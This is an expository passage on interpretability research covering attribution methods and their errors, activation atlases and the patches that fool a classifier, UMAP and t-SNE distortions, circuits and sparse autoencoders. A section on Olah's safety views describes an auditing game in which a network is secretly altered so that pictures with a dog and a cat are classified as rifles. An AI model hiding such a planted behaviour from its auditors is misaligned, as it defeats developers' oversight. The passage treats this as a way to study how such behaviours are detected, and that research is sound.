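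*Integrated gradients* uses one path, a straight line from a starting point, called the baseline, to the actual activations, and averages the gradient along it. With a baseline of zero, it gives the ear and the snout 3 each, which add up to the correct total. Qiqi Yan, who helped invent the method, was one of the article's reviewers.

The choice of baseline can change the result, as Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network on handwritten digits whose pixels ran from 0 for black to 1 for white. They made a copy of the network for pixels that ran from −1 to 0, and adjusted the constants added in its first layer so that both networks gave the same output for every digit.

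For a white pixel and a first-layer neuron with a weight of 2, the calculation might look like this:

| | Original network | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron's output | 2 × 1 + 0 = 2 | 2 × 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × pixel | 2 | 0 |

The gradient is the same in both networks, but multiplying it by the pixel value gives different explanations of identical behaviour. Integrated gradients had the same problem with a baseline of zero. A black image worked as a baseline for this shift but failed for others. Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every input and compensated for it inside the network, which made the checkerboard appear in the explanation of a digit.

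This objection applies less strongly to the Distill interfaces, which multiply the gradient by a hidden activation instead of a pixel value. This is because an activation of zero in InceptionV1 normally means that the channel did not respond, whereas the pixel value that represents black is set by convention.

Seven months after the article appeared, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether explanations depend on what a network has learned. The researchers, who included the article's acting editor, Justin Gilmer, replaced the weights of an image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recalculated the saliency maps. A map that stays the same while the network loses everything it learned cannot explain what the network learned.

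Randomising parts of the network changed the plain gradient maps, as it should, but had no effect on those from Guided Backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients. The maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients were more misleading. They still showed the outline of a bird after several parts had been randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative values had been destroyed almost immediately.

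The outline remains because it comes from the photograph. A black pixel has a value of zero, so it contributes zero whatever the gradient is, and even random gradients leave the shape of a white digit on a black background. The Distill interfaces could mislead similarly. Channels respond strongly at the dog and the cat, so activation times gradient will tend to be large there even if the gradients are meaningless. A map that highlights the dog is therefore weak evidence that the attribution is correct.

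GradCAM, however, passed the tests. It averages each channel's gradient in the last convolutional layer (the last that runs the same detectors at every position) and multiplies the average by the channel's activations, which is close to the article's attribution by position. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the test results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation also passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, so failing the original tests is less conclusive than it first seemed. Still, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cited nine studies that cast doubt on saliency methods.

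### Attribution inside the network

Most of the early criticism concerned attribution from the output back to the pixels, through the whole network. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues replied that attribution between neighbouring layers is sound because the calculation there is essentially linear.

Suppose a neuron multiplies the two activations from the earlier example by weights of 0.4 and −0.1 and adds the results. Its output is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. The weights are also the gradients, so the attributions of 1.2 and −0.5 add up exactly to the output.

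For layers further apart, they relied on their experience that attribution from the output to high-level features had been much more consistent than attribution to the input. They did not think path-dependence was a dominating concern. They gave no measurements, and consistent results don't show that the attributions are correct.

Later researchers measured the error directly, mostly in language models. In *activation patching*, they replace one component's activation with its value from a different prompt and record how the output changes. This is accurate but needs a separate run for every component. *Attribution patching* estimates the output changes for all components at once by multiplying each component's gradient by the change in its activation. If the replacement value is zero, the estimate is activation times gradient with the sign reversed.

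*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the two on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from about 7% to 69% of the whole range of effects. In GPT-2, one component had the 7th largest effect on a task of choosing between two names, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. An interface that lists only the top 10 or 20 components would leave it out.

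The estimate was wrong mainly because it assumes a linear relationship, while the network's later calculations are nonlinear. Suppose an output is the square of an activation, which falls from 3 to 0. The output changes by −9, but the gradient at 3 is 6, so the estimate is 6 × (−3) = −18. Adding a curvature term of +9 gives the exact change.

Zhang and Wang used a similar correction in several steps. It reduced the error from 19.8% to 3.5% when the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chose between names, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% on factual questions.

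If later calculations cause most of the error, attribution should work better near the output, as the Distill researchers expected. Consistent with this, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) found that the estimates were generally good except in the earliest layers. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found the opposite pattern in π0.5, a model that controls robots. For most kinds of change to the input, the estimates were reasonably good in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones. Across the whole comparison, the estimates did not correlate significantly with the measured effects.

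Other studies also found errors, but not always the same kind. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects of connections between components, and were about twice as large as those effects. *AtP* (2024) found that the method can miss a component when large positive and negative effects cancel out. The method still did better than the other quick methods tested in that paper.

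These studies make it hard to rely on the researchers' experience alone, but none of them used InceptionV1, so they do not give an error rate for the Labrador interfaces. A practical compromise is to use the quick estimate to select components and then test the important ones directly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) proposes also using a few direct tests to correct the remaining estimates.

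### Testing an explanation by changing the model

Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients instead of activation times gradient, but integrated gradients does not suit every question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to small changes. The result applies to methods whose attributions always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, and which treat inputs that act separately in a consistent way.

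The difficulty appears even with a single activation. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 2 as an activation goes from 0 to 2, then falls to 1.2 when the activation reaches 3. Integrated gradients assigns the activation +1.2, the total change in the score. A user might conclude that raising the activation further would raise the score, when it would probably lower it. The gradient is −0.8, which has the correct sign, but activation times gradient is −2.4, which is not the total change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommended deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times with different inputs.

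Hilton and colleagues tested their explanation by editing the model's weights. Their interface had identified a feature for buzzsaws, which the player must avoid, and the edit removed the feature's effect on later layers. Over 10,000 levels, the share failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. The interface had therefore found a feature that the model used to avoid buzzsaws.

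When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original model failed 32.2% of levels because of them. The edited model failed less often, so it must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws that the interface had missed. Some attributions also had the wrong sign, and a buzzsaw could appear to raise predicted success at one position and lower it at a neighbouring one. The researchers' best guess was that the model had learned from things that usually appear together. For example, if reaching the end of a level should raise predicted success by 2%, the model could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the long wall beside it, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result.

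People can draw wrong conclusions even from correct numbers. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues wrote that a trustworthy interface should not lead its users to false beliefs about the model. But their article includes no user study, so it gives no evidence that the Labrador interfaces meet this standard. A simple test would be to let people use the interfaces, then ask them to predict how the scores for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" would change if someone covered the puppy's ear.

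## Activation atlases

The Labrador interfaces explain one photograph at a time. Someone who wanted to know what a whole layer of InceptionV1 can represent would have to go through thousands of photographs and remember what they saw. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, by Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and colleagues, puts a million activation vectors on a single map and draws a picture for each small area.

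"Activation Atlas" maps combinations of neurons because the network rarely uses one neuron alone. It compares neurons to letters and their combinations to words, which teach a reader more about English than the alphabet does. In 2014 Andrej Karpathy had arranged photographs by the activations they caused in a network. This put similar photographs together, but viewers had to guess what made their activations similar. The atlas shows feature visualizations in place of the photographs.

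### From a million photographs to one map

An atlas covers one layer. Carter and colleagues built it in six steps:

1. Run one million randomly chosen training photographs through the network.
2. Pick one random position in each photograph, away from the edges, and record the activation vector there. This gives a million lists of, for example, 512 numbers.
3. Use a program called UMAP, or an older one called t-SNE, to give each vector a place on a flat plane.
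4. Draw a grid over the plane and average the vectors in each cell.
5. Optimise an image for each average.
6. Label each cell with the class it most supports, and if desired make its picture larger where there are more activations.

UMAP and t-SNE are both designed to keep each point close to its neighbours from the original space. Directions on the resulting map have no meaning of their own.

The fifth step uses a modified form of feature visualization. Let v be the average vector for a cell and h the activation vector that the new image produces. The usual method maximises the dot product h·v, but Carter and colleagues found it helpful to maximise

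```
(h·v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖·‖v‖)^n
```

This is the dot product multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between h and v. Suppose v = (1, 0), so the cell contains only the first channel, and compare two candidate images with n = 2:

| | h = (2, 2) | h = (1.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 2 | 1.5 |
| Cosine | 0.71 | 1 |
| Weighted score | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The first image scores higher on the dot product alone, although half of what it activates does not belong in the cell, and the second scores higher on the weighted score. Rescaling the activations so that they spread more evenly in all directions also improved the pictures, though the researchers did not fully understand why.

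The labels come from attribution averaged over all the activations in a cell, so they don't show how an activation's effect varies with context. A patch of water may count towards "sea lion" in one photograph and have little effect in another. In early layers the averages are so small that the top label is fairly arbitrary.

### What the maps showed

The atlas of mixed4c, a layer about halfway through the network, has animal heads in its top left corner. The cells below show fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, beaches and open water. The watery cells have labels such as "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus" though they show no animals, so the network seems to use the background as evidence for the animal.

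Text and people are on the other side. ImageNet has few classes for people, so the cells showing people support classes for things that people wear or use, such as "bow tie" and "flute". The skin colour in the pictures is nearly uniform, and Carter and colleagues suspected that this came from the training photographs.

Concepts become more specific in later layers. The cells that support "cabbage" show vague textures in the early layer mixed3b, generic leaves in mixed4c, and leaves curled into balls in the last layer, mixed5b. Some concepts also seem to merge. In mixed4c, sand and water appear in separate cells that both support "sandbar", while in mixed5b a single picture contains both.

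To find what supports one class, the researchers made each picture more transparent the less it contributed to that class. For "fireboat", three areas of mixed4d stood out, showing windows, cranes and water. The windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the network needs other evidence to tell the two apart, such as water for "fireboat" and buildings for "streetcar".

The atlas shows that windows, a crane and water each support the label "fireboat", but it does not show the connections through which later neurons would combine them. The attributions from mixed4d are also only estimates, whereas those from mixed5b are exact.

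### Maps of a single class

An atlas can also show only the activations relevant to a chosen class. Such a *class activation atlas* can keep just the activations that support that class more than any other, or those that contribute strongly to it even if they support another class more.

The choice of rule matters for a class such as "snorkel". Suppose a view of murky water contributes 0.5 to "snorkel" and less to every other class, while a fish contributes 2 to "snorkel" and 4 to a class of fish. The first rule keeps the water and drops the fish, while the second, with a threshold of 1, keeps the fish and drops the water. Carter and colleagues wanted the second rule for cases like this, where fish and snorkellers often appear together.

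They then laid out the remaining activations again, usually with t-SNE, which gave better results here than UMAP. In Carter's announcement for Google, the atlas for "red fox" contains pointed ears, white snouts in red fur, and woods or snow. The "ibex" atlas has rocky hillsides as well as horns and brown fur, and the "artichoke" atlas includes purple flowers, presumably the plant's blossoms.

To compare two classes, the researchers set each activation's horizontal position by how much more it supported one class than the other. They used t-SNE only for the vertical position, to put similar activations together.

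### Fooling the classifier with a baseball

The comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver" showed an odd picture of something round, shiny and metallic on the scuba side. It most strongly supported the class "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues concluded that the network was using locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. When they pasted a similar picture into a photograph of a snorkeller, the classification shifted towards "scuba diver".

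In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", a picture on the shark side looked like a baseball. The red stitching apparently activated the same detector as a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the top label to "great white shark", and adding a larger one changed it to "baseball".

The third case compared "frying pan" with "wok". OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*, by Olah and Schubert, explains that the network had learned some sensible differences, for example that woks are rounder and deeper. But the network also treated noodles as evidence for a wok. Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the score for "frying pan", but by less than the earlier patches had lowered the scores for the original labels. A weaker effect was to be expected because the noodles lay nearer the middle of the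 comparison.

Schubert tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the class to be disguised. They changed the label to the intended one in about 2 out of 5 photographs. When he also chose the most effective size and which of the four corners to use, the rate rose to about 1 in 2. He compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check that it did not work merely by covering the evidence for the correct label. According to OpenAI, the noodles worked 45% of the time and some of the other patches up to 93%.

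In this test, people looked at a display, predicted how the network would behave, and were right fairly often. The Labrador interfaces had no such test. It is less clear how often a reading of an atlas is right in general. The researchers selected the ten patches themselves, and warned that not every comparison yields a working patch and not every picture in an atlas has an effect. They did not report how many ideas they had tried and dropped, and they tested only one network.

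This is also not an efficient way to attack a classifier. Carter and colleagues pointed out that adversarial patches, which a program optimises to cause a wrong answer, work far more reliably. They valued their own patches because people had designed them from an understanding of the model, and they had not known that such patches existed until they saw the class atlases.

The patches exposed two faults. The baseball and locomotive patches depend on detectors that respond to more than one thing, which is also the problem with polysemantic neurons. The noodle patch depends on a correlation, probably because the training set had more noodles in woks than in frying pans. OpenAI considered the noodle case especially interesting because unfair and biased decisions can arise in the same way.

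OpenAI researchers later made a similar discovery in CLIP, a model that links pictures and text. Fortune (2021) reported that they studied its neurons and found a bias involving written words and symbols that someone could use to make the model misidentify things.

### What an atlas leaves out

An atlas can show only activations that occurred in the sample. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 activations were often enough to cover a layer, but coverage also depends on which photographs the activations come from. If none of the photographs contains a tractor, the atlas will not show tractors, even if the network can recognise them.

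The atlas also loses information about how concepts combine. Every activation vector is a mixture of several hundred channels, and the number of possible mixtures is enormous. The researchers used sampling to find the mixtures that the network actually uses, but the atlas no longer shows what each one consists of, so it gives little help to someone who wants to imagine a new combination. This is a serious gap for a group that wanted people to think with a network's concepts, and the researchers had only a vague idea that matrix factorization might help to close it.

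The averages can mislead too. In the nine-pixel picture, a plain vertical edge had the activation vector (2, 0), a plain horizontal edge had (0, 2), and the corner had (1, 1). If both edges fell into one cell of the grid, their average would be

```
((2, 0) + (0, 2)) / 2  =  (1, 1)
```

and the atlas would show a corner where there were only straight edges. Smaller cells make this less likely but give the viewer more pictures to take in. In some of their interactive diagrams, Carter and colleagues made the cells smaller as the user zoomed in. They also tried grouping the original vectors with standard clustering methods, which would avoid the grid, but thought the resulting pictures were harder to interpret. That was their own judgement, with no test on other people.

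An atlas's layout depends on the program and its settings, and each new atlas gets a new layout. Similar features therefore appear in unrelated places in the atlases of two layers, or of two slightly different models, and a user has to find them by eye. Carter and colleagues admitted that comparing the atlases of two such models revealed almost nothing, which made atlases inadequate for researchers who want to see how a change affected a model. Building an atlas also took between several minutes and several hours.

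### Reading meaning into the layout

Scientists in many fields use UMAP and t-SNE, especially biologists who measure the activity of thousands of genes in single cells. Most of the later criticism of these methods comes from such uses, but it applies to any map made with them.

*UMAP* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, already cautioned that it gives short distances priority over long ones and may be a poor choice for someone interested mainly in the overall structure of the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed how severe the problem can be for t-SNE. That program turns distances into probabilities. For a point i, the probability that it picks j as its neighbour is

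```
p(j | i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²)  /  Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)
```

where d is the distance between two points and σ_i sets the size of the neighbourhood around i. The program then looks for a flat arrangement with similar probabilities. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top of the fraction and each term at the bottom by the same factor. The factor cancels, so the map does not change.

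Suppose a dataset has two clear clusters, and add 99 to every squared distance:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a cluster | 1 | 100 |
| Squared distance between clusters | 9 | 108 |
| Distance within a cluster | 1 | 10 |
| Distance between clusters | 3 | 10.4 |

t-SNE can draw the same two well-separated clusters for a dataset in which points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same cluster, and for an altered version in which they are only 4% further apart. Bergam and colleagues altered real measurements of 2,638 cells in this way, and the resulting map was almost indistinguishable from the original. They also proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others. Earlier researchers had proved that t-SNE separates clusters that are distinct enough, so the clusters on a map may well be real, but the map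 does not show how distinct they are.

Both methods involve chance, so an obvious check is to run them several times. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) applied UMAP repeatedly to 31 datasets. For a dataset made of circles, the apparent number of clusters changed from run to run. But for points drawn from a single smooth cloud, 1,000 runs showed almost the same dense and sparse areas, even though these were only noise. Adding a little random noise to the data before each run helped expose such false patterns.

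How much this matters depends on what the map is for, and biologists disagree about that. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) judged maps of single-cell data counterproductive even for exploration. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after projection, and found an average mismatch equivalent to keeping fewer than 14 of them. They calculated that preserving the distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions.

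Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, agreed about the distances but disagreed with the conclusion. In their tests, the maps kept fewer than 40% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, but a cell's neighbours on the map predicted its type correctly more than 90% of the time. They recommended using the maps to form hypotheses and then checking them against the original data.

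The atlas seems to depend on roughly the property that Lause and colleagues found. If a cell of the grid contains different activations for fur, their average will probably still look like fur, whether or not they were each other's closest neighbours. But Lause and colleagues studied gene measurements, and there is some contrary evidence from neural network activations. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) reports on activations from DeepRx, a network that decodes radio signals. After UMAP, a clustering program found 1,176 groups with no clear physical meaning. Without UMAP, it found 139 groups, which were easier to interpret. The paper suggests that UMAP may have split continuous regions.

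Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers and sorted the tasks people use such maps for. They considered t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, though Bergam's proof casts doubt on using t-SNE to find outliers. They considered both unsuitable for judging cluster density, distances between clusters, or how well classes separate.

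By that standard, some observations in the atlas article are much more reliable than others. Carter and colleagues described a vague "mammalian" blob in mixed4a that divides into distinct "peninsulas" over the next layers. That may be true of the network, but the shape of the map is weak evidence for it. They also traced paths across the map, including one from a single person to a crowd and one from water over beaches to rocky cliffs, but warned that they did not know what these paths did in the original space. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists non-existent trajectories among the known faults of such maps, so the warning was sensible.

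The evidence for the patches is stronger because the researchers found them with a display whose horizontal axis measured attribution directly, and tested them on the network.

### Painting with concepts

Carter and colleagues hoped that people would use atlases to make pictures as well as to study networks. They imagined dipping a brush into a "tree" activation and painting with it. The user would fill a grid with activations from an atlas, and a program would optimise an image to produce those activations. GANPaint already had brushes for a few kinds of object, but an atlas would offer thousands of choices, including some without names.

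The closest later version starts from sparse features. These are a large set of directions, and a sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation vector from only a few of them. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, in *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, found such features in an image generator. They previewed each one by giving the generator an empty prompt and switching on that feature alone. Features from one stage of the generator produced recognisable objects, and features from another produced textures. Their demo, *One-Step is Enough*, lets a user paint a feature onto part of a generated picture.

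Nick Cammarata, who had studied curve detectors with the Distill group, later worked on Paint With Ember, a fuller painting tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025) describes the tool, which uses the same generator. At the stage that sets the overall composition, the generator divides a picture into 16 × 16 patches, and Goodfire's autoencoder represents each patch with a few of 10,240 features.

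A picture can have hundreds of active features, too many for a painter to handle. Goodfire therefore combined them with non-negative matrix factorization, and credits the idea to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. With four concepts, the two tables are

```
W:  256 × 4         strength of each concept in each patch
H:    4 × 10,240    mixture of features in each concept
```

Painting, dragging and erasing change W. Changing what a concept contains, such as turning a sailboat into a ship with large sails, changes a row of H. The generator then continues from the edited activations to produce the image.

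This restores some of what the atlas had lost. A user can see which features make up a concept and combine them in new ways. Painting with a mixture of features produced a convincing cat's head, while painting with only the strongest of them produced a rather odd creature. Other features represent actions. When Goodfire applied a feature for holding one's face in distress to a monkey, the monkey held its face with its paws, so the feature's effect depended on its surroundings.

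The tool still takes a written prompt. In early versions, the prompt could conflict with the painted canvas and produce confusing results, and after testing with users Goodfire restricted the prompt to setting the style. Goodfire published examples but no measurements of whether painters got the pictures they intended. The examples show that a concept palette can work, but not that it works better than a prompt.

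Goodfire also used UMAP to map the 10,240 features. Each point is one feature with its own picture, so the map has no grid or averaging, and users can click on some of the features to paint with them. As in any UMAP layout, the distances between points may be unreliable. Some pictures are also misleading, because a few features are active only in the corners of an image or along its top edge, and a picture of an object cannot show that.

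### Searching and summarising images

The second hope was that users could search large collections of photographs by activation, pointing to a place in an atlas instead of describing a visual quality in words. The demo by Surkov and colleagues offers a small version of this by displaying the images that most activate whichever feature the user selects. In Goodfire's map, users instead type keywords to find features, which a language model labelled from three sample pictures each. This is convenient, but it requires users to describe what they want in words, which the atlas was meant to make unnecessary.

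Carter and colleagues were even more excited about similar tools for other kinds of model, including text models. Willison's *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* describes an interactive browser that OpenAI released with a method for splitting GPT-4's activations into 16 million patterns, many of them interpretable. Users explore these patterns one at a time, much as in a semantic dictionary.

"Activation Atlas" also proposes using an atlas like a histogram, to summarise a large set of photographs. Someone could run an unfamiliar collection through the network and see which areas of the map filled up. This would be more informative than counting colours, because the areas represent things such as fur or buildings. But the number of activations in one cell depends partly on how far UMAP has spread out that region, so it is safer to compare whole regions than single cells.

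Atlases are also hard to use for comparing two collections of photographs. Two separate atlases would not line up, so the new photographs would have to go onto an existing map. Chari and Pachter placed evenly spread random points on a UMAP layout made from real cell data, and the points took on structure like that of the real data. An unfamiliar collection could come to resemble the old one in the same way. Counting how often each sparse feature is active would avoid this problem, because it requires no map.

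## The move from interfaces to circuits and sparse features

Activation atlases and the other Distill interfaces had mostly left out the weights between neurons, through which a network combines features such as a fireboat's windows, crane and water. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues studied these weights and made claims about what InceptionV1 computes, which other researchers could show to be wrong. The earlier articles had instead proposed ways to display a network, and a display can be helpful or confusing but can't be disproved.

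### Features, circuits and a car detector

Most interpretability research looked for simple explanations of a whole network. Olah and colleagues proposed studying single neurons and even single weights, for thousands of hours if necessary. They claimed that networks consist of features, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that people can study both rigorously. They defined a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, such as a single neuron in the simplest case. They also claimed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, which they called universality.

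"Zoom In" (2020) described its claims about neural networks as speculative. It modelled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two survive in modern biology and the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong, but stating them clearly was still useful.

One of their circuits detects cars. A neuron in the layer mixed4c takes its input from window and wheel detectors in earlier layers, and it looks for windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom. Suppose its weights were:

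| | Windows | Wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | +1 | −1 |
| Bottom half | −1 | +1 |

An upright car might produce a window activation of 3 in the top half and a wheel activation of 2 in the bottom half, which gives 3 + 2 = 5. If the car is upside down, the result is −3 − 2 = −5, which the network replaces with zero. A neuron that ignored position would respond equally to both. The weights therefore encode the rough layout of a car, and swapping the two rows of weights should make the neuron respond to upside-down cars.

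In the next layer, the researchers were surprised to find that the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of giving cars another neuron of their own. They took this as evidence for superposition, because the network already had a neuron for cars and so could evidently tell cars from dogs before it mixed them. A later layer can still recover the dog feature as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together.

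Another circuit, spanning four layers, detects dogs' heads. One pathway responds to heads that face left and another to heads that face right. The two pathways suppress each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. The network could have detected any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, so the researchers were somewhat surprised that training had produced such an orderly circuit.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" offered much less evidence for universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks, than for its other claims, and called that evidence anecdotal. It reported curve detectors and a few other simple features in several networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, but did not compare whole circuits. If universality turned out to be mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and start again whenever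 those models changed.

### How to judge an explanation

Olah and colleagues thought that interpretability researchers did not agree on what to study or how to evaluate results. They compared the field to the early stage of a science that Thomas Kuhn describes in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, before a community has a shared paradigm. Researchers from deep learning often wanted a benchmark to score interpretability methods, while those from human-computer interaction often preferred user studies. *Zoom In* objected that such standards tend to measure a method's usefulness and may not establish whether its findings are true.

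The article proposed borrowing the standard of natural science instead. Researchers would study a network much as biologists study an organism, making claims about it and trying to disprove them. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. For a very small circuit, researchers can even check a claim mathematically. But such claims cover only a tiny part of what a model does. Olah and colleagues thought that, with enough effort, researchers could break down claims about a model's behaviour into claims about circuits, but they had not yet done this for a whole model.

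This standard suits the work on curve detectors, because a user study can show that photographs help people more than optimised images do, but not how a neuron detects a curve. However, the standard left the programme's original hope untested. A claim about a circuit can be true without giving anyone a new way to think, and only a study of people could show whether it does.

The article also defended qualitative results. It pointed out that microscopes languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published his drawings, which included the first picture of a cell. That is a fair reply to the complaint that looking at neurons is unscientific. But the comparison with cells depends on universality, since cell biology would be a much smaller subject if every species had completely different cells.

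### Learning from a model that does not act

Olah also had safety reasons for this work, which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. Hubinger wrote the post after long exchanges with Olah, but warned that it was his own interpretation.

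Olah cared most about using interpretability to audit models. Developers would inspect a model before releasing it, and if it had learned something dangerous they would discard it and try again. His team at OpenAI practised with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered a network, for example by making it classify any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to identify the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah also hoped that developers would design models from an understanding of how they work, and that people would give feedback on a model's reasoning during training, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had proposed.

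The last use on Olah's list was *microscope AI*. Many people expected advanced AI to consist of agents, which can do harm by acting in the world. Developers of a microscope would instead train a model only to predict data, then look inside it to find out what it had learned, and people would use that knowledge to decide what to do. Olah's example was Google Translate, which produces translations. The corresponding microscope would be an interface to all the knowledge about language inside the translation model.

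In Carter and Nielsen's terms, asking a model for a translation is cognitive outsourcing, while studying the model's knowledge might change how a linguist thinks about language. Olah said that Carter and Nielsen's thinking had deeply influenced the idea, and that Nick Cammarata had coined its name.

Olah mostly agreed with the main objection, that developers of agents would probably outcompete developers of microscopes, so he put more hope in the other uses. Hubinger thought microscopes might be enough for some time if the leading group of developers had very good tools and a large lead.

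The idea also works only if people can interpret advanced models. Olah expected models to become harder to interpret at first as they grew beyond the simplest kinds, because medium-sized models lack the capacity for the right concepts and use confused ones. They would then become easier to interpret until they reached roughly human ability, after which their concepts would still be precise but increasingly alien. He had noticed that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later found that larger and newer vision models were no easier to understand, which counts against his expectation. But they tested single units, so better concepts might still have existed as combinations of neurons.

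### An interface for a game-playing network

*Understanding RL Vision* kept the interactive style of the earlier Distill articles and added the kind of test that *Zoom In* had called for. It studied a network that plays the game CoinRun. The network receives one small picture of the game at a time, and uses it to estimate its chance of collecting the coin at the end of the level and to assign probabilities to nine possible actions.

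The interface plays back a recorded game with video controls and a timeline. Coloured patches mark objects that raise the estimate as "good news", such as a coin, and those that lower it as "bad news", such as a buzzsaw. Hilton and colleagues used it to examine the roughly 1 in 200 levels that the player failed. In one of them, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the player was in mid-air. The network has no memory, so it steered too far to the right and could not avoid the buzzsaw when it reappeared. Elsewhere, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for one frame because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The researchers chose these examples because they were clear.

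Feature visualization failed on this network, producing only featureless clouds of colour. None of the researchers' many adjustments made a noticeable difference, so they showed patches from real game frames instead. They suspected that a player can get through CoinRun by recognising small arrangements of pixels, and that this method works in the game but gives unpredictable results on the much wider range of images an optimiser can produce.

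They also found that features became easier to interpret when the network trained on more varied levels:

| | 100 training levels | 100,000 training levels |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen levels completed | 62% and 64% | 99% in both runs |
| Features rated interpretable, on average | 20% | 84% |

Two researchers each rated two networks for every number of training levels. Their ratings were subjective, and for one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher gave 52.5% and the other 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues called the results primarily illustrative and considered the link between variety and interpretability highly unproven.

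Their stronger evidence came from changing the network's weights to make it ignore a feature. If v is the feature's direction and h is an activation vector, the edit makes the next layer behave as if it had received

```
h' = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²)·v
```

For h = (3, 1) and v = (1, 1), this gives (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1), which has no component along v. Besides the buzzsaw edit, the researchers made one for enemies that move left, which raised the share of levels failed because of those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%.

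Even so, the labels in such an interface can be too simple. The coin in CoinRun is normally at the end of the level, and when other researchers later moved it, trained agents often ran past it to the end. A feature whose example pictures all contain coins may therefore depend mostly on something else that appears near the end of a level. Coins can appear in the pictures that activate the feature most strongly even if they add only a little to its activation.

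### How a sparse autoencoder works

Neurons with several meanings severely limited what anyone could learn from circuits. *Zoom In* suggested it might be possible to "unfold" a network so that each feature had its own neuron. Sparse autoencoders do something similar without changing the network, and researchers now use them mainly on language models.

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations z, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds x from the list. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the version in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models:

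```
features         z = JumpReLU(x·W_enc + b_enc)
reconstruction   x̂ = z·W_dec + b_dec

training minimises  ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(number of active features)
```

JumpReLU keeps every score that reaches a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. The two parts of the training goal reward accurate reconstruction and the use of few features.

A network with two neurons can illustrate how this separates three features. Suppose cats point in the direction (1, 0), cars in (0, 1) and dogs in (0.6, 0.8). The second neuron then responds to both cars and dogs. The autoencoder multiplies the activations by each direction to get three scores, and keeps those of at least 4.5:

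| Picture | Neurons | Scores for cat, car, dog | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 3 | Cat, 5 |
| Car | (0, 5) | 0, 5, 4 | Car, 5 |
| Dog | (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | Dog, 5 |

The autoencoder rebuilds the dog's activations as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). It could also have rebuilt them from 3 parts cat and 4 parts car, but that uses two features instead of one. If a cat and a car appear together, the neurons are at (5, 5), the scores are 5 for cat, 5 for car and 7 for dog, and the autoencoder wrongly adds a dog. Sparse features work best when only a few of the possible concepts are present at once, which is also the condition for the network to store them in superposition.

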